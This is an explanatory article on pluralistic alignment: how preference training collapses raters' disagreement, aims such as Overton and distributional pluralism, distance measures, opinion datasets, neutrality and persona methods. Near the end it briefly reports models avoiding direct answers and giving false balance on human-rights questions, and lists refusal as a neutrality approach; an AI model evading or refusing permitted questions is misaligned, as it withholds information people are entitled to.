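# Generating Answers That Represent Diverse Opinions When Nothing Is Known About the User

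## What to answer when the person asking is unknown

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which fragment of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with extra training. People ask them contested questions about topics such as abortion, immigration or local traffic, which have no single established answer and on which reasonable people disagree. Pluralistic alignment is the area of AI research that studies how a model should respond to such questions, whose opinions its answers should represent, and how to check that they do.

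Work on the related problem of personalisation starts from a known user. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) expresses the goal as a reward function r(x, y, u), which scores how well answer y to question x suits user u. The developer looks for a model that gives the highest expected reward for each user. The information about u comes from a user profile, which might include the person's age, country, stated beliefs or recent choices between answers. In theory, this would resolve most disagreement, since each person gets the answer that suits them. But when *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) paired answers of equal general quality that differed only in how well they met one user's needs, the best current models for predicting human preferences still struggled to pick the right one.

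Often there is no user profile. A new visitor has no history, and Xie and colleagues point out that even returning users tend to leave too little feedback to learn from. The function then lacks its user input, and the builder has three options. The builder can guess a likely user from the wording of the question, but this risks stereotyping. The builder can also average over all users, and standard training does something close to this by default. Or the builder can try to represent the range of people who might be asking, instead of looking for the one answer that suits one person.

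### How a model learns from human preferences

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection, much of it from the internet. The result is a base model. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that this stage favours diversity to some extent, because a model that predicts well will give each answer to a question about as often as internet users do.

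Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen examples or rewards. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies a target answer for each question, and training makes the model more likely to give that answer. Nobody can write the ideal answer to most open questions, but people can usually say which of two drafts they prefer, so developers pay raters to compare pairs of answers.

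From these comparisons they train a reward model, a second model that takes a question and an answer and returns a single score r. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that a rater picks answer y over answer z at σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). If the scores are equal, this probability is 50%, and if y scores 2 points higher, it is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

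Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the scores to train the language model. The language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal end point. Each answer's new probability is proportional to its probability under the starting model times e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and a larger β means a weaker penalty. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common shortcut, is designed to reach the same end point without a separate reward model.

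### What happens to the raters' disagreement

The reward model takes a question and an answer as input, but not u, so it has no information about who the raters are or who the later users will be. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects the ratings but is missing from the model's input "hidden context". The main example is the rater's identity, and another is the criterion the rater had in mind.

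They prove that training under hidden context ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers it to another answer in the pool. The proof assumes unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a reward model that can give each answer any score. At the best fit, changing any single score slightly can't improve the fit, so each answer y's total predicted wins against the pool must equal its total actual wins. The predicted total is the same increasing function of the reward r(y) for every answer, so an answer with more actual wins always gets a higher reward.

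Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A over B over C, and 40% rank them B over C over A. The table gives the share of raters who prefer the row's answer to the column's, and the sum of those shares. (Summing instead of averaging leaves the order unchanged.)

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

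B wins, although 60% of the raters think A is the best answer. This result depends on C, even though C is not a serious contender. Without C, A beats B by 60 to 40. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the same reversal with five people and three colours. Three of the five rank blue first, but red gets 7 pairwise wins, compared with 6 for blue and 2 for green. This is a problem for a system that samples its candidate answers from a language model, because the number of drafts resembling C depends on chance, and more of them would widen B's lead.

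The reward model also doesn't show that the raters disagreed. Solving the fitting condition for this case gives rewards of about 1.24 for A, 1.54 for B and 0 for C. Raters who all slightly preferred B, and chose a little erratically, would produce exactly the same reward model. Reinforcement learning then enlarges the small gap between A and B. If they start equally probable and β is 10, B becomes about 21 times as probable as A. Someone who asks the question gets B and has no way of knowing that most raters wanted a different answer.

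B has some merit. Nobody ranked it last, and Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as rewarding broad acceptability, which is sensible if a group needs a compromise. They also repeat the classic complaint that Borda favours the bland over the distinctive. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that smoothing can erase rare but important preferences. The more basic problem for a builder who wants to represent the raters is that no single winner, whether A or B, would do so.

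With only two answers in the pool, Borda follows the majority, which can also do harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose users rate whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users are well off and find the information a slight nuisance, the chatbot learns to leave it out, and the 20% who may depend on the grant never hear of it. The ratings record which answer each person prefers, but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method that uses only such comparisons can reliably identify the answer with the highest average benefit.

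They also point to an incentive problem. In the three-answer case, the 60% could make A win by falsely reporting that they prefer A over C over B. The scores would then be 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B.

Real datasets depart from the theorem's ideal conditions, so the Borda result is less universal than it may sound. Developers often collect one label per pair, or keep only the majority vote of several raters. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that with labels of this kind, the reward model ranks first any answer that beats every other answer in the recorded labels. With majority voting, that answer is A. With a single label per pair, the result depends on chance. If a different random rater judges each pair, A wins both its contests only 36% of the time, B wins both of its own 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 24% of the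 time. Majority voting doesn't represent the 40% minority of raters any better, since it removes even the influence they had under Borda, and the paper finds that RLHF still fails its test of fairness between groups of raters.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, keeps some trace of the dispute by replacing the single score with a spread of possible scores. They tried it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness ratings alone, 77% for the harmlessness ratings alone, and 53% when the researchers mixed the two. A developer can learn from this that raters split over an answer, but not which viewpoints divided them.

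How much the range of a finished model's answers narrows depends on its training. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the example of a question about income inequality where people choose among four policies in shares of 55, 20, 15 and 10%, but the model puts 99% of its probability on the first. The evidence suggests that the main cause is preference optimisation, meaning RLHF and related methods. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning has no inherent bias towards similar answers. Answers were too similar or too varied depending on the model and the data, and further fine-tuning brought them closer to the target in both cases.

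### Four aims for an answer

The standard definitions of alternatives to a single best answer come from Sorensen and colleagues, who start by separating correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from all backgrounds would accept it. An answer is reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Developers may add restrictions, for instance on safety. The set of all reasonable answers to a question is its Overton window, a term from political science for the range of policies the public considers acceptable at a given time.

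Three kinds of pluralism follow:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents all the reasonable viewpoints on a question within one answer.
- **Steerable pluralism:** someone names a viewpoint, value or group, and the model gives an answer that faithfully follows from it.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a reference population gives it, the reference population being the people whose opinions the builder has decided to represent.

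A fourth aim is to write a consensus statement, a single text that people with different opinions can each endorse. Sorensen and colleagues treat this aim separately, as pleasing a "jury", and a social welfare function combines the jurors' approval scores into one.

An invented question shows how much these differ: "Should the city close its centre to cars?" Suppose 50% of residents answer yes, 30% answer yes with exemptions (perhaps for disabled drivers and deliveries), and 20% answer no. The example closely follows one in Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*.

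| Aim | What a resident gets from the model |
|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | One answer that explains all three positions and the reasons people hold them |
| Steerable pluralism | After the instruction "answer as someone who wants the centre open to cars", a fair statement of the case against closure |
| Distributional pluralism | A single position; out of 1,000 residents who ask, about 500 get "yes", 300 "yes, with exemptions" and 200 "no" |
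| Consensus statement | A proposal that all three camps might sign, such as a one-year trial closure with exemptions and a public review at the end |

Overton pluralism is the natural choice for advising one unknown reader. The reader sees the positions side by side and can find their own among them, or change their mind. But the answer is long, and somebody has to decide which positions fall within the window. If they decide carelessly, the answer gives a fringe claim the same standing as a well-supported one, which journalists call false balance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each position has, so the answer on the city centre could mention that half of residents favour full closure and a fifth oppose any closure.

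Distributional pluralism is better suited to simulating a public. A researcher testing a questionnaire before paying for a real survey wants the model's replies to vary as residents' replies would. It is an odd way to give advice, because one resident in five would be told "no" as if it were the answer, while another resident asking the same question would be told "yes". It also reproduces common opinions that are harmful, and it needs a definite population, which is fairly clear for a traffic question in one city but not for a chatbot with users in every country.

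A consensus statement suits a group that must make a decision. The council has to either close the centre or keep it open, so a statement that most residents can accept may help it more than a summary of their different positions.

Steerable pluralism can still apply when the user is unknown, even though nobody has named a viewpoint at the start. The builder can name the viewpoints by asking the model to answer as one kind of resident after another (persona prompting) and then assembling the answers. The user may also say something about themselves partway through the conversation. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, treat a model's default answer as a fallback that such information should override. For example, an assistant may suggest a recipe with meat, but should change its suggestion if it learns that the user is vegan.

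### Comparing a model's shares with the public's

Distributional pluralism needs a measure of how far the model's shares, Q, lie from the population's shares, P. The simplest is total variation distance. Take the difference between the two shares for each answer, ignore the sign, add up, and halve:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

The result is the fraction of the model's replies that would have to switch to another answer for the shares to match. If all the model's replies to the question about the city centre are "yes", the differences are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and TV is 0.5.

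Jensen–Shannon distance gives more weight to answers that one side leaves out. It compares P and Q with their midpoint, M = ½(P + Q), using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖M) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/M(y)), which measures how poorly M approximates P. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), and the distance is its square root. With base-2 logarithms, both range from 0 when the shares are identical to 1 when they have no answer in common.

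For the model that always says "yes", M is (0.75, 0.15, 0.10). KL(P‖M) is 0.208 and KL(Q‖M) is 0.415, so the divergence is 0.311 and the distance is 0.56. Using natural logarithms instead of base 2 would give a distance of 0.46, and mistaking the divergence for the distance would produce an even larger error. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask researchers to state which quantity and which base they use.

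Here are four imaginary models against the residents' 50/30/20:

| Model's shares (yes / with exemptions / no) | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon distance (base 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 60 / 40 / 0 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 70 / 10 / 20 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 33 / 33 / 33 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The second and third models have the same total variation, but the second never answers "no", and its Jensen–Shannon distance is 50% larger. Neither measure directly shows that a viewpoint is missing, so Wu and Bodhwani recommend a separate check for answers with zero probability. The model in the last row gives the three answers equal probability and scores best of the four, even though it overstates the opposition by two thirds.

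Sorensen and colleagues used Jensen–Shannon distance to measure how far the answers of base models and their fine-tuned versions were from people's answers to multiple-choice questions in international surveys. For US respondents, the distance rose after fine-tuning from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma 7B and from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. Fine-tuning increased the distance for nearly all the models they tried, as the theory predicts. The exception was GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire, but the researchers could not confirm that the two versions they had were the same model before and after fine-tuning. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so these results are weak evidence of the size of the effect today.

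### Why success at one aim does not carry over

A perfect Overton model gives every resident the same three-part answer. If it has to pick one option, as in a survey, it might say "yes" every time, for a total variation of 0.5. A perfect distributional model has a total variation of 0, but each of its replies contains only one of the three viewpoints, so its coverage (the share of the reference viewpoints that an answer contains) is a third. It would therefore do badly on tests of Overton pluralism such as OvertonBench, which are based on the content of single answers. Sorensen and colleagues concede that the two aims may conflict within one model.

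Consensus statements can hide disagreement. Everyone may sign a statement supporting the trial closure, but a reader could not tell from it that a fifth of the city wanted no closure at all. Wu and Bodhwani caution against assuming that broad agreement preserves the underlying distribution of disagreement.

Matching the whole population does not guarantee matching the groups within it either. In one constructed example, two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question. In the first group 80% say yes, and in the second 20% do. A model that swaps the two groups' answers still matches the overall 50/50 split, with a total variation of 0, but its error within each group is 0.6. If the groups were people who live in the centre and people who drive in from the suburbs, a council relying on that model would get each group's majority view backwards, despite the model's perfect overall score.

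Dierking and colleagues tested how fine-tuning affects steerability. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two actions that express opposite ends of a cultural value, such as individualism and collectivism. They fine-tuned three models (GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4) towards one end and tested them on new questions throughout training. Under supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side by default on nearly every question. With more training, they also became worse at arguing the other side on request, which all three had done well at first. DPO and RLHF had the same two effects in the models the researchers tried them on.

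The two losses are separate, though. The final Llama-3.1 models had lost almost all their steerability and almost all their ability to recognise which of two answers expressed a given value. After the researchers briefly trained these models on recognition alone, steerability on new questions rose above 90%, but the one-sided default was largely unchanged. The researchers acknowledge that part of the recovery may come from the similar wording of the recognition and steering prompts. Training towards a single value is also cruder than anything a company would do to a product. Still, a model retrained this way would pass a test of steerable pluralism while giving the same side of the argument to everyone who had not said who they were.

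## Collecting opinions and deciding which belong in the answer

To cover the reasonable viewpoints on a question, a builder first has to find out what they are. Distributional pluralism also requires knowing how many people hold each one. Public collections of opinions differ in who supplied the views and who checked them, and their gaps carry over into any model trained or tested on them.

### Where the opinions come from

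Surveys give the best evidence of how many people hold a view, because polling organisations recruit and weight respondents to resemble a whole population. Three datasets adapt survey results for use with language models. OpinionQA, the dataset behind *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), draws on the American Trends Panel, a series of US polls by Pew Research Center, and breaks the answers down by 60 demographic groups. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, built GlobalOpinionQA from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, built the larger SubPOP from further American Trends Panel polls and the US General Social Survey.

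Survey respondents choose from options someone else wrote. On one GlobalOpinionQA question, about 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose a strong economy as more important than a good democracy. These percentages are useful, but they don't include people's reasons, which an Overton answer needs. They also don't show how many people would have called it a false choice. And because GlobalOpinionQA gives only one set of percentages per country, it can't show which groups of Russians disagree with each other.

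Ratings of chatbot replies are closer to the situation a builder cares about. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) first asked participants for their demographics, their values in their own words, and how they thought a model should behave. Each participant then held about six conversations with chatbots, two of them on something controversial in their own community or country. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

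Every score in PRISM links to a participant's profile, so a researcher can see who liked which answer. In one cluster of near-identical prompts asking whether God exists, seven of the participants were religious and seven were not. But a participant may have given a reply a low score because it was evasive or badly laid out rather than because they disagreed with it. Kirk and colleagues found that refusals and formatting affected the scores. They also told the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, which leaves little room for several viewpoints.

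In a crowd discussion, participants write statements and vote on each other's, so views can come up that no researcher anticipated. (DeliberationBank, a later collection of people's written opinions, is used for research on summarising them.) But the people who join may be the ones who already care about the topic. Kirk and colleagues also point out that deliberating in a group may produce different results from asking people one at a time. The builder therefore has to decide whether the answer should represent what people think before or after they hear each other's views.

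Finally, a language model can write the views. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) built the ValuePrism dataset by giving GPT-4 short situations that people had typed into an online demo and having it list the values, rights and duties that bear on each. Telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, for example, sets honesty against the friend's well-being. Three crowdworkers checked each item in a 10% sample and unanimously approved 91% of the items. They suggested missing items only 0.35% of the time.

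That last figure is weak evidence that the lists are complete. Thinking of a missing value is much harder than recognising a sensible one, and the researchers say the crowdworkers didn't seem to find it easy. A separate study with 613 people from varied backgrounds found no significant differences between groups in how much they agreed with the listed values. A list of values also doesn't show which viewpoints people hold, since two residents can both care about safety and still disagree about cars in the city centre. OP-GRPO, a method for training a model to give Overton answers, uses a cleaned version of this data.

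| Dataset | Size | Who supplied the views | Who judged them | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 1,498 questions | Pew's question writers | US poll respondents | One country, in English |
| GlobalOpinionQA | 2,556 questions | Designers of two international surveys | National survey respondents | No groups within countries |
| SubPOP | 3,362 questions; about 70,000 sets of answer shares, each for one group | Designers of two US surveys | US survey respondents | One country, no reasons |
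| PRISM | 8,011 conversations; 68,371 scored replies | 21 language models | 1,500 online workers born in 75 countries | English speakers only; scores mix style with opinion |
| ValuePrism | 218,000 values, rights and duties for 31,000 situations | GPT-4 | Crowdworkers, on a 10% sample | Anything GPT-4 left out |

### Views that raters never see

Language models wrote the replies in PRISM, as in most rating datasets, so raters can't choose a view that no model offered. Suppose all four drafts about the city centre support closing it to cars. A resident who wants it kept open to cars still has to pick one, perhaps the shortest, and the dataset then records a preference for short answers. Recruiting more such residents doesn't help, because they can't register their objection either.

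Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how serious this problem is. They took 60 everyday requests to a chatbot, such as travel recommendations and help with writing, and prepared three replies to each, one balanced and two from opposite ends of a scale of values. Most sets used one of two scales derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, which put individual autonomy first.

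The polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people across nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of the requests and chose between the three prepared replies and a default reply from Meta's Llama 3.3. In every country the average preference was close to balanced, but many people leaned towards each combination of values.

The researchers then collected replies to the same requests from 21 models and used GPT-4o to place them on the two scales. GPT-4o was correct 80–91% of the time on the prepared replies. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side, and only 41% of people had preferences within the models' range.

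Drawing several drafts from the same model hardly helps. A set of four contained at least one traditional reply 15% of the time and at least one survival reply 30% of the time. If drafts were independent and all requests alike, 15% would mean that about 4% of single drafts are traditional, since 1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15. A 90% chance of getting a traditional reply would then require 57 drafts, and more if some requests almost never produce one. Raising the temperature, which makes the model choose each next piece of text more randomly, did not reliably widen the range of values either.

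Asking for variety did help. The researchers told a single model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values", so that once a set includes one kind of reply, another of the same kind is less likely. They call this negatively correlated sampling. It raised the share of sets with a traditional reply to 60% and the share with a survival reply to 53%, although the prompt mentions neither.

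To test whether this matters for training, Zhang and colleagues took the opening prompts from PRISM and compared three sets of replies: the original ones from 21 models, independent drafts from Llama 3.3, and varied drafts from Llama 3.3. GPT-4o acted as the rater, always choosing the reply that better fitted one value, such as "traditional". Models fine-tuned on either set of independently drawn replies expressed that value better than the original models only about as often as chance, while models fine-tuned on the varied drafts did so about 70–90% of the time. The test used no human preferences, and GPT-4o both labelled the data and judged the results. It is good evidence that the choice of drafts limits what a model can learn, but it doesn't show that real users would be happier.

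The team used the same sampling to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the same replies for each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can observe disagreement directly. For 44% of the comparisons, raters also explained their choice, which partly supplies the reasons that surveys lack. A model still writes the replies, so any view it leaves out when asked for "diverse values" will also be missing from the data.

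### How far to trust a small group's numbers

A builder who wants to represent particular groups, and not only the population as a whole, soon runs short of respondents. For a share p among n randomly chosen people, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose 30% of respondents oppose closing the city centre. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is 2.8 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 27 and 33%. With 40 respondents, the margin is 14 points, and the true share could be anywhere from 16 to 44%. Forty is realistic because a poll of 1,000 people split evenly into five age bands and five regions has 40 people in each combination. The margin for the difference between two such groups is about 20 points, so even a large gap between them may be due to chance.

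Small samples can also miss a viewpoint entirely. If 2% of a group holds a view, there is a 45% chance that none of 40 respondents will express it, but practically no chance that all of 1,000 will fail to. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes random sampling and ignores any bias from who signs up to a paid-work site. Wu and Bodhwani conclude that finer groups are informative only when the data can support them.

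Suh and colleagues estimated the noise in real surveys by drawing new samples from the original respondents and measuring how much the answers changed. Their measure, Wasserstein distance, accounts for the order of the options, so predicting "very unlikely" when most people said "somewhat likely" is a bigger error than predicting "very likely". On OpinionQA, the average distance between samples was 0.031, compared with 0.178 for a guess that gives every option an equal share. A model that comes within about 0.03 of the survey is therefore about as accurate as a new sample of people would be.

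Both the size of the sample and who is in it matter. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting random groups of 10 to 100 participants choose one model for everybody. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the population as a whole rated poorly. In the US data, groups of 100 white participants chose models that suited the whole population slightly better on average than those chosen by representative groups of 100, but non-white participants were worse off.

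### What to do when raters disagree

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested what developers lose by keeping only the majority's rating of a reply in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate replies to gender-related prompts for toxicity and four other qualities, using five-point scales. About three people rated each of the 1,761 replies, and the raters disagreed in roughly 85% of cases. The researchers then fine-tuned seven models on five versions of the toxicity ratings and had GPT-4o mini score the resulting models' replies for toxicity.

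| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority rating. Averaging the ratings worked almost as well, even though an average doesn't show who disagreed or how. If three people rate a reply 1, 1 and 5, the majority rating is 1 but the average rounds to 2, so the third person's rating changes the label. The benefit may come mainly from counting dissenting ratings, rather than from keeping them separate. Using only the replies whose raters all agreed did poorly, but that result is hard to interpret because that rule left only about 260 of the 1,761 replies to learn from.

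The study measured toxicity, so it doesn't show that models trained on every rating present more viewpoints. It still gives builders good reason to store the individual ratings, since they can compute a majority or an average later but can't recover individual ratings from a majority label.

The ratings also show the limits of sorting people by demographic group. Men rated replies as 18% less toxic than women did, but people in the same group also disagreed a great deal. Agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group the researchers compared, on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. OvertonBench groups people by their opinions instead.

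### Which views count as reasonable

A builder who has collected a wide range of views still has to leave some out. Under the 2024 roadmap by Sorensen and colleagues, a view is reasonable if it has suggestive evidence or the agreement of a significant part of the population. This definition allows for scientific hypotheses that few people have heard of and moral positions that no evidence could settle, but it also seems to allow popular mistakes. For example, if a quarter of residents believe that traffic deaths rose during a trial closure of the city centre, their belief could count as reasonable even if police records show that deaths fell.

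Since the roadmap separates correct answers from reasonable ones, it is probably best read as excluding from the window anything that contradicts a correct answer. In practice, the builder has to separate the factual part of a question from the part about values. The answer should state what happened to traffic deaths as a fact, perhaps adding that many residents believe otherwise. It should present the range of views on whether fewer deaths justify longer journeys, because that is a question of values.

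Fringe views are harder, because the roadmap doesn't define how large a "significant" part of the population is. Any cut-off is subject to sampling error. At 5%, two people out of 40 would be enough to admit a view. Whether a view passes also depends on the reference population, since a position that 3% of a country holds may be the majority view in one religious community. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a builder could list the unreasonable answers to a question instead of the reasonable ones, and use a second model to check replies for them. People may find it easier to agree on what to exclude, but this check can't detect a missing reasonable view.

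The main objection to presenting many views is that it can create false balance. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) also raises this objection, and adds that long answers can overload readers. To avoid false balance, the roadmap proposes stating how much support or certainty each view has. Support and certainty can differ, so an answer needs to state both when, for example, 30% of the public but almost no specialists believe a claim. This approach also depends on the model getting the figures right, which Sorensen and colleagues say the models of 2024 struggled to do.

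### Why no selection is fully neutral

Fisher and colleagues argue that no boundary could be politically neutral, because moderate views are also a political position and saying nothing tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality rests on particular values, such as tolerance. Nobody could confirm that a model was neutral, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and a developer's intentions are hard to observe. Bias can also come from the training data and the raters. A model that is neutral on average may still favour one side in a particular reply.

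The argument is convincing against complete neutrality. An Overton answer that endorses nothing still has to include some views and put one of them first. It doesn't follow that all answers are equally biased, and Fisher and colleagues agree, borrowing from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree. They also acknowledge that a narrower kind may be possible, in which the justification for a political principle doesn't rely on one idea of the good life being superior. They propose eight ways to approximate neutrality:

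| Approximation | Applies to | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | One answer | The model declines to answer | May withhold information people need, such as their rights |
| Avoidance | One answer | The model gives related facts but no direct answer | Frustrating, and the choice of facts can imply a view |
| Reasonable pluralism | One answer | The model presents all reasonable views | Length and false balance |
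| Output transparency | One answer | The model labels its answer as biased | The answer can still do harm |
| Uniform neutrality | One system | The model treats all users and comparable topics alike | No adaptation to the user |
| Reflective neutrality | One system | The model mirrors each user's leaning | Reinforces what users already believe |
| System transparency | One system | The developer publishes the system's biases | Users who know of a bias can still be swayed |
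| Neutrality through diversity | All systems | Systems with different leanings compete | Contradictory answers, and some unsafe systems |

Reflective neutrality can't be used when the user is unknown. Reasonable pluralism, which is close to Overton pluralism, can be combined with uniform neutrality by giving every user the same range of views.

Fisher and colleagues also tested which approach models took. On questions of political opinion, GPT-4o presented several views 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in about 21% of its replies. On universal human rights, where the researchers thought a direct answer was appropriate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views 69% of the time, which is false balance by their standard, and avoided the question another 17%. These models are now old, and GPT-4o labelled the replies, agreeing with human checkers 75% of the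 time.

Some developers publish rules for such cases. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. When OpenAI released the February 2025 version, it said that its models should answer politically or culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully, without promoting an agenda. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on that version, lists two relevant rules: "Assume an objective point of view", which sets the default, and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum", which resembles steerable pluralism.

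TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, a critical article on the Model Spec, argues that a model can't supply "important context" without controversy because people disagree about which context is important.

Anthropic has also relied on written instructions. Fisher and colleagues cite its system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, as an example of telling a model to avoid subjective political questions. But written principles may not be enough. Anthropic had trained an earlier model on principles that included considering perspectives from outside the US, but when Durmus and colleagues gave it the questions in GlobalOpinionQA, its answers were closest to those of people in the US, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

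## Giving the model personas or user information to answer from

A persona is a description of a real or invented person, given to a model so that it answers as that person might. Researchers designed most persona methods for known users, but developers can also use them when the user is unknown. They describe many people who might be asking, have the model answer as each of them, and combine the answers.

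How to combine the replies depends on the aim. For an Overton answer, the builder sorts them by viewpoint and has a model write one text that presents each viewpoint once. *Plurals* (2024) introduces software in which simulated people, called agents, each answer from a persona. A "structure" sets which agents see each other's answers, and a moderator can summarise the exchange. The personas can come from the American National Election Studies, a survey of US voters.

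For distributional pluralism, the builder needs shares instead of a summary. If each persona stands for a group g, the population's answers are a weighted mixture of the groups' answers:

P(y | x) = Σ w_g P(y | x, g)

Here x is the question, y is an answer, and w_g is the group's share of the reference population. The groups must cover everyone without overlapping, so a builder can't use both "women" and "people over 65" as groups.

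The formula also explains the earlier case of a model that swaps two equal groups' answers but still matches the total. Suppose 80% of people in the centre and 20% of people in the suburbs want the centre closed to cars, but the model predicts 20% and 80%. The error in the total is the weighted sum of the groups' errors, −0.6 and +0.6, which cancel when the weights are equal. They no longer cancel if people from the centre cast 70% of the votes in a referendum. In that case, 62% of voters will support closure, but the model will predict 38%.

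### What to tell the model about each person

The simplest information to supply is a demographic label. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* tested three ways of telling nine early models which US group to answer for. The label appeared in the answer to an earlier survey question, in a short biographical reply, or in an instruction such as "pretend you are a Democrat". Most models moved modestly closer to the group's real answers, but all the gaps in representation found without labels remained.

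People who share a demographic label often disagree. *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions* (Hwang, Majumder and Tandon, 2023) compared pairs of US survey respondents with the same demographics and found agreement of only about 0.4 to 0.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The researchers then gave GPT-3 different facts about individual respondents and had it predict their answers to other questions.

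| What GPT-3 knew about the person | Answers predicted exactly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 43% |
| Demographics and political ideology | 47% |
| Eight past opinions most relevant to the question | 52% |
| All of these | 54% |

Giving the model a user's past opinions helped more than giving it labels, and three relevant opinions (51%) did almost as well as eight. GPT-3 is long out of date, so the order of the rows is more informative than the percentages.

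However, a list of past answers is hard to read or correct. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tried condensing the list into a value profile, a short text about what a person cares about. An encoder model writes the profile from some of the person's past ratings, and a decoder model uses it to predict how the person rated other items. The researchers trained only the decoder, which helps keep the profiles readable.

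To compare kinds of information, they trained a separate decoder for each kind and one that knew nothing about the rater. They scored each decoder by its loss, which is −log of the probability it gave to the rating the person actually chose. The usable information in a description is the amount by which it lowers the average loss:

information = loss without the description − loss with it

If a decoder gives the true rating a probability of 50% without the description and 60% with it, the gain for that rating is log₂(0.6/0.5), or about 0.26 bits.

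The four largest datasets covered political opinions, hate speech, toxic replies and moral judgments. Past ratings were generally the most informative, followed by value profiles and then demographics, and the best profiles kept over 70% of the usable information in the ratings. Demographics added little except on OpinionQA, where they beat the profiles. This makes sense because they included political affiliation there, which is a strong guide to answers in a political survey. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) found that training on people's survey answers brought a model's simulated beliefs much closer to those of real ethnic groups. Similarly, including the participants' backgrounds in the training data made little difference.

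When a user has no past ratings, a builder can use profiles based on other people's ratings. Sorensen and colleagues searched 100 profiles for a small set that best predicted everyone's ratings when each rater was given the best-fitting profile in the set. On OpinionQA and the toxicity data, eight profiles predicted ratings about as well as giving every rater their own profile. Two profiles kept 51% and 60% of the usable information. The method worked less well on hate speech and moral judgments, where opinions may not fall into a few groups.

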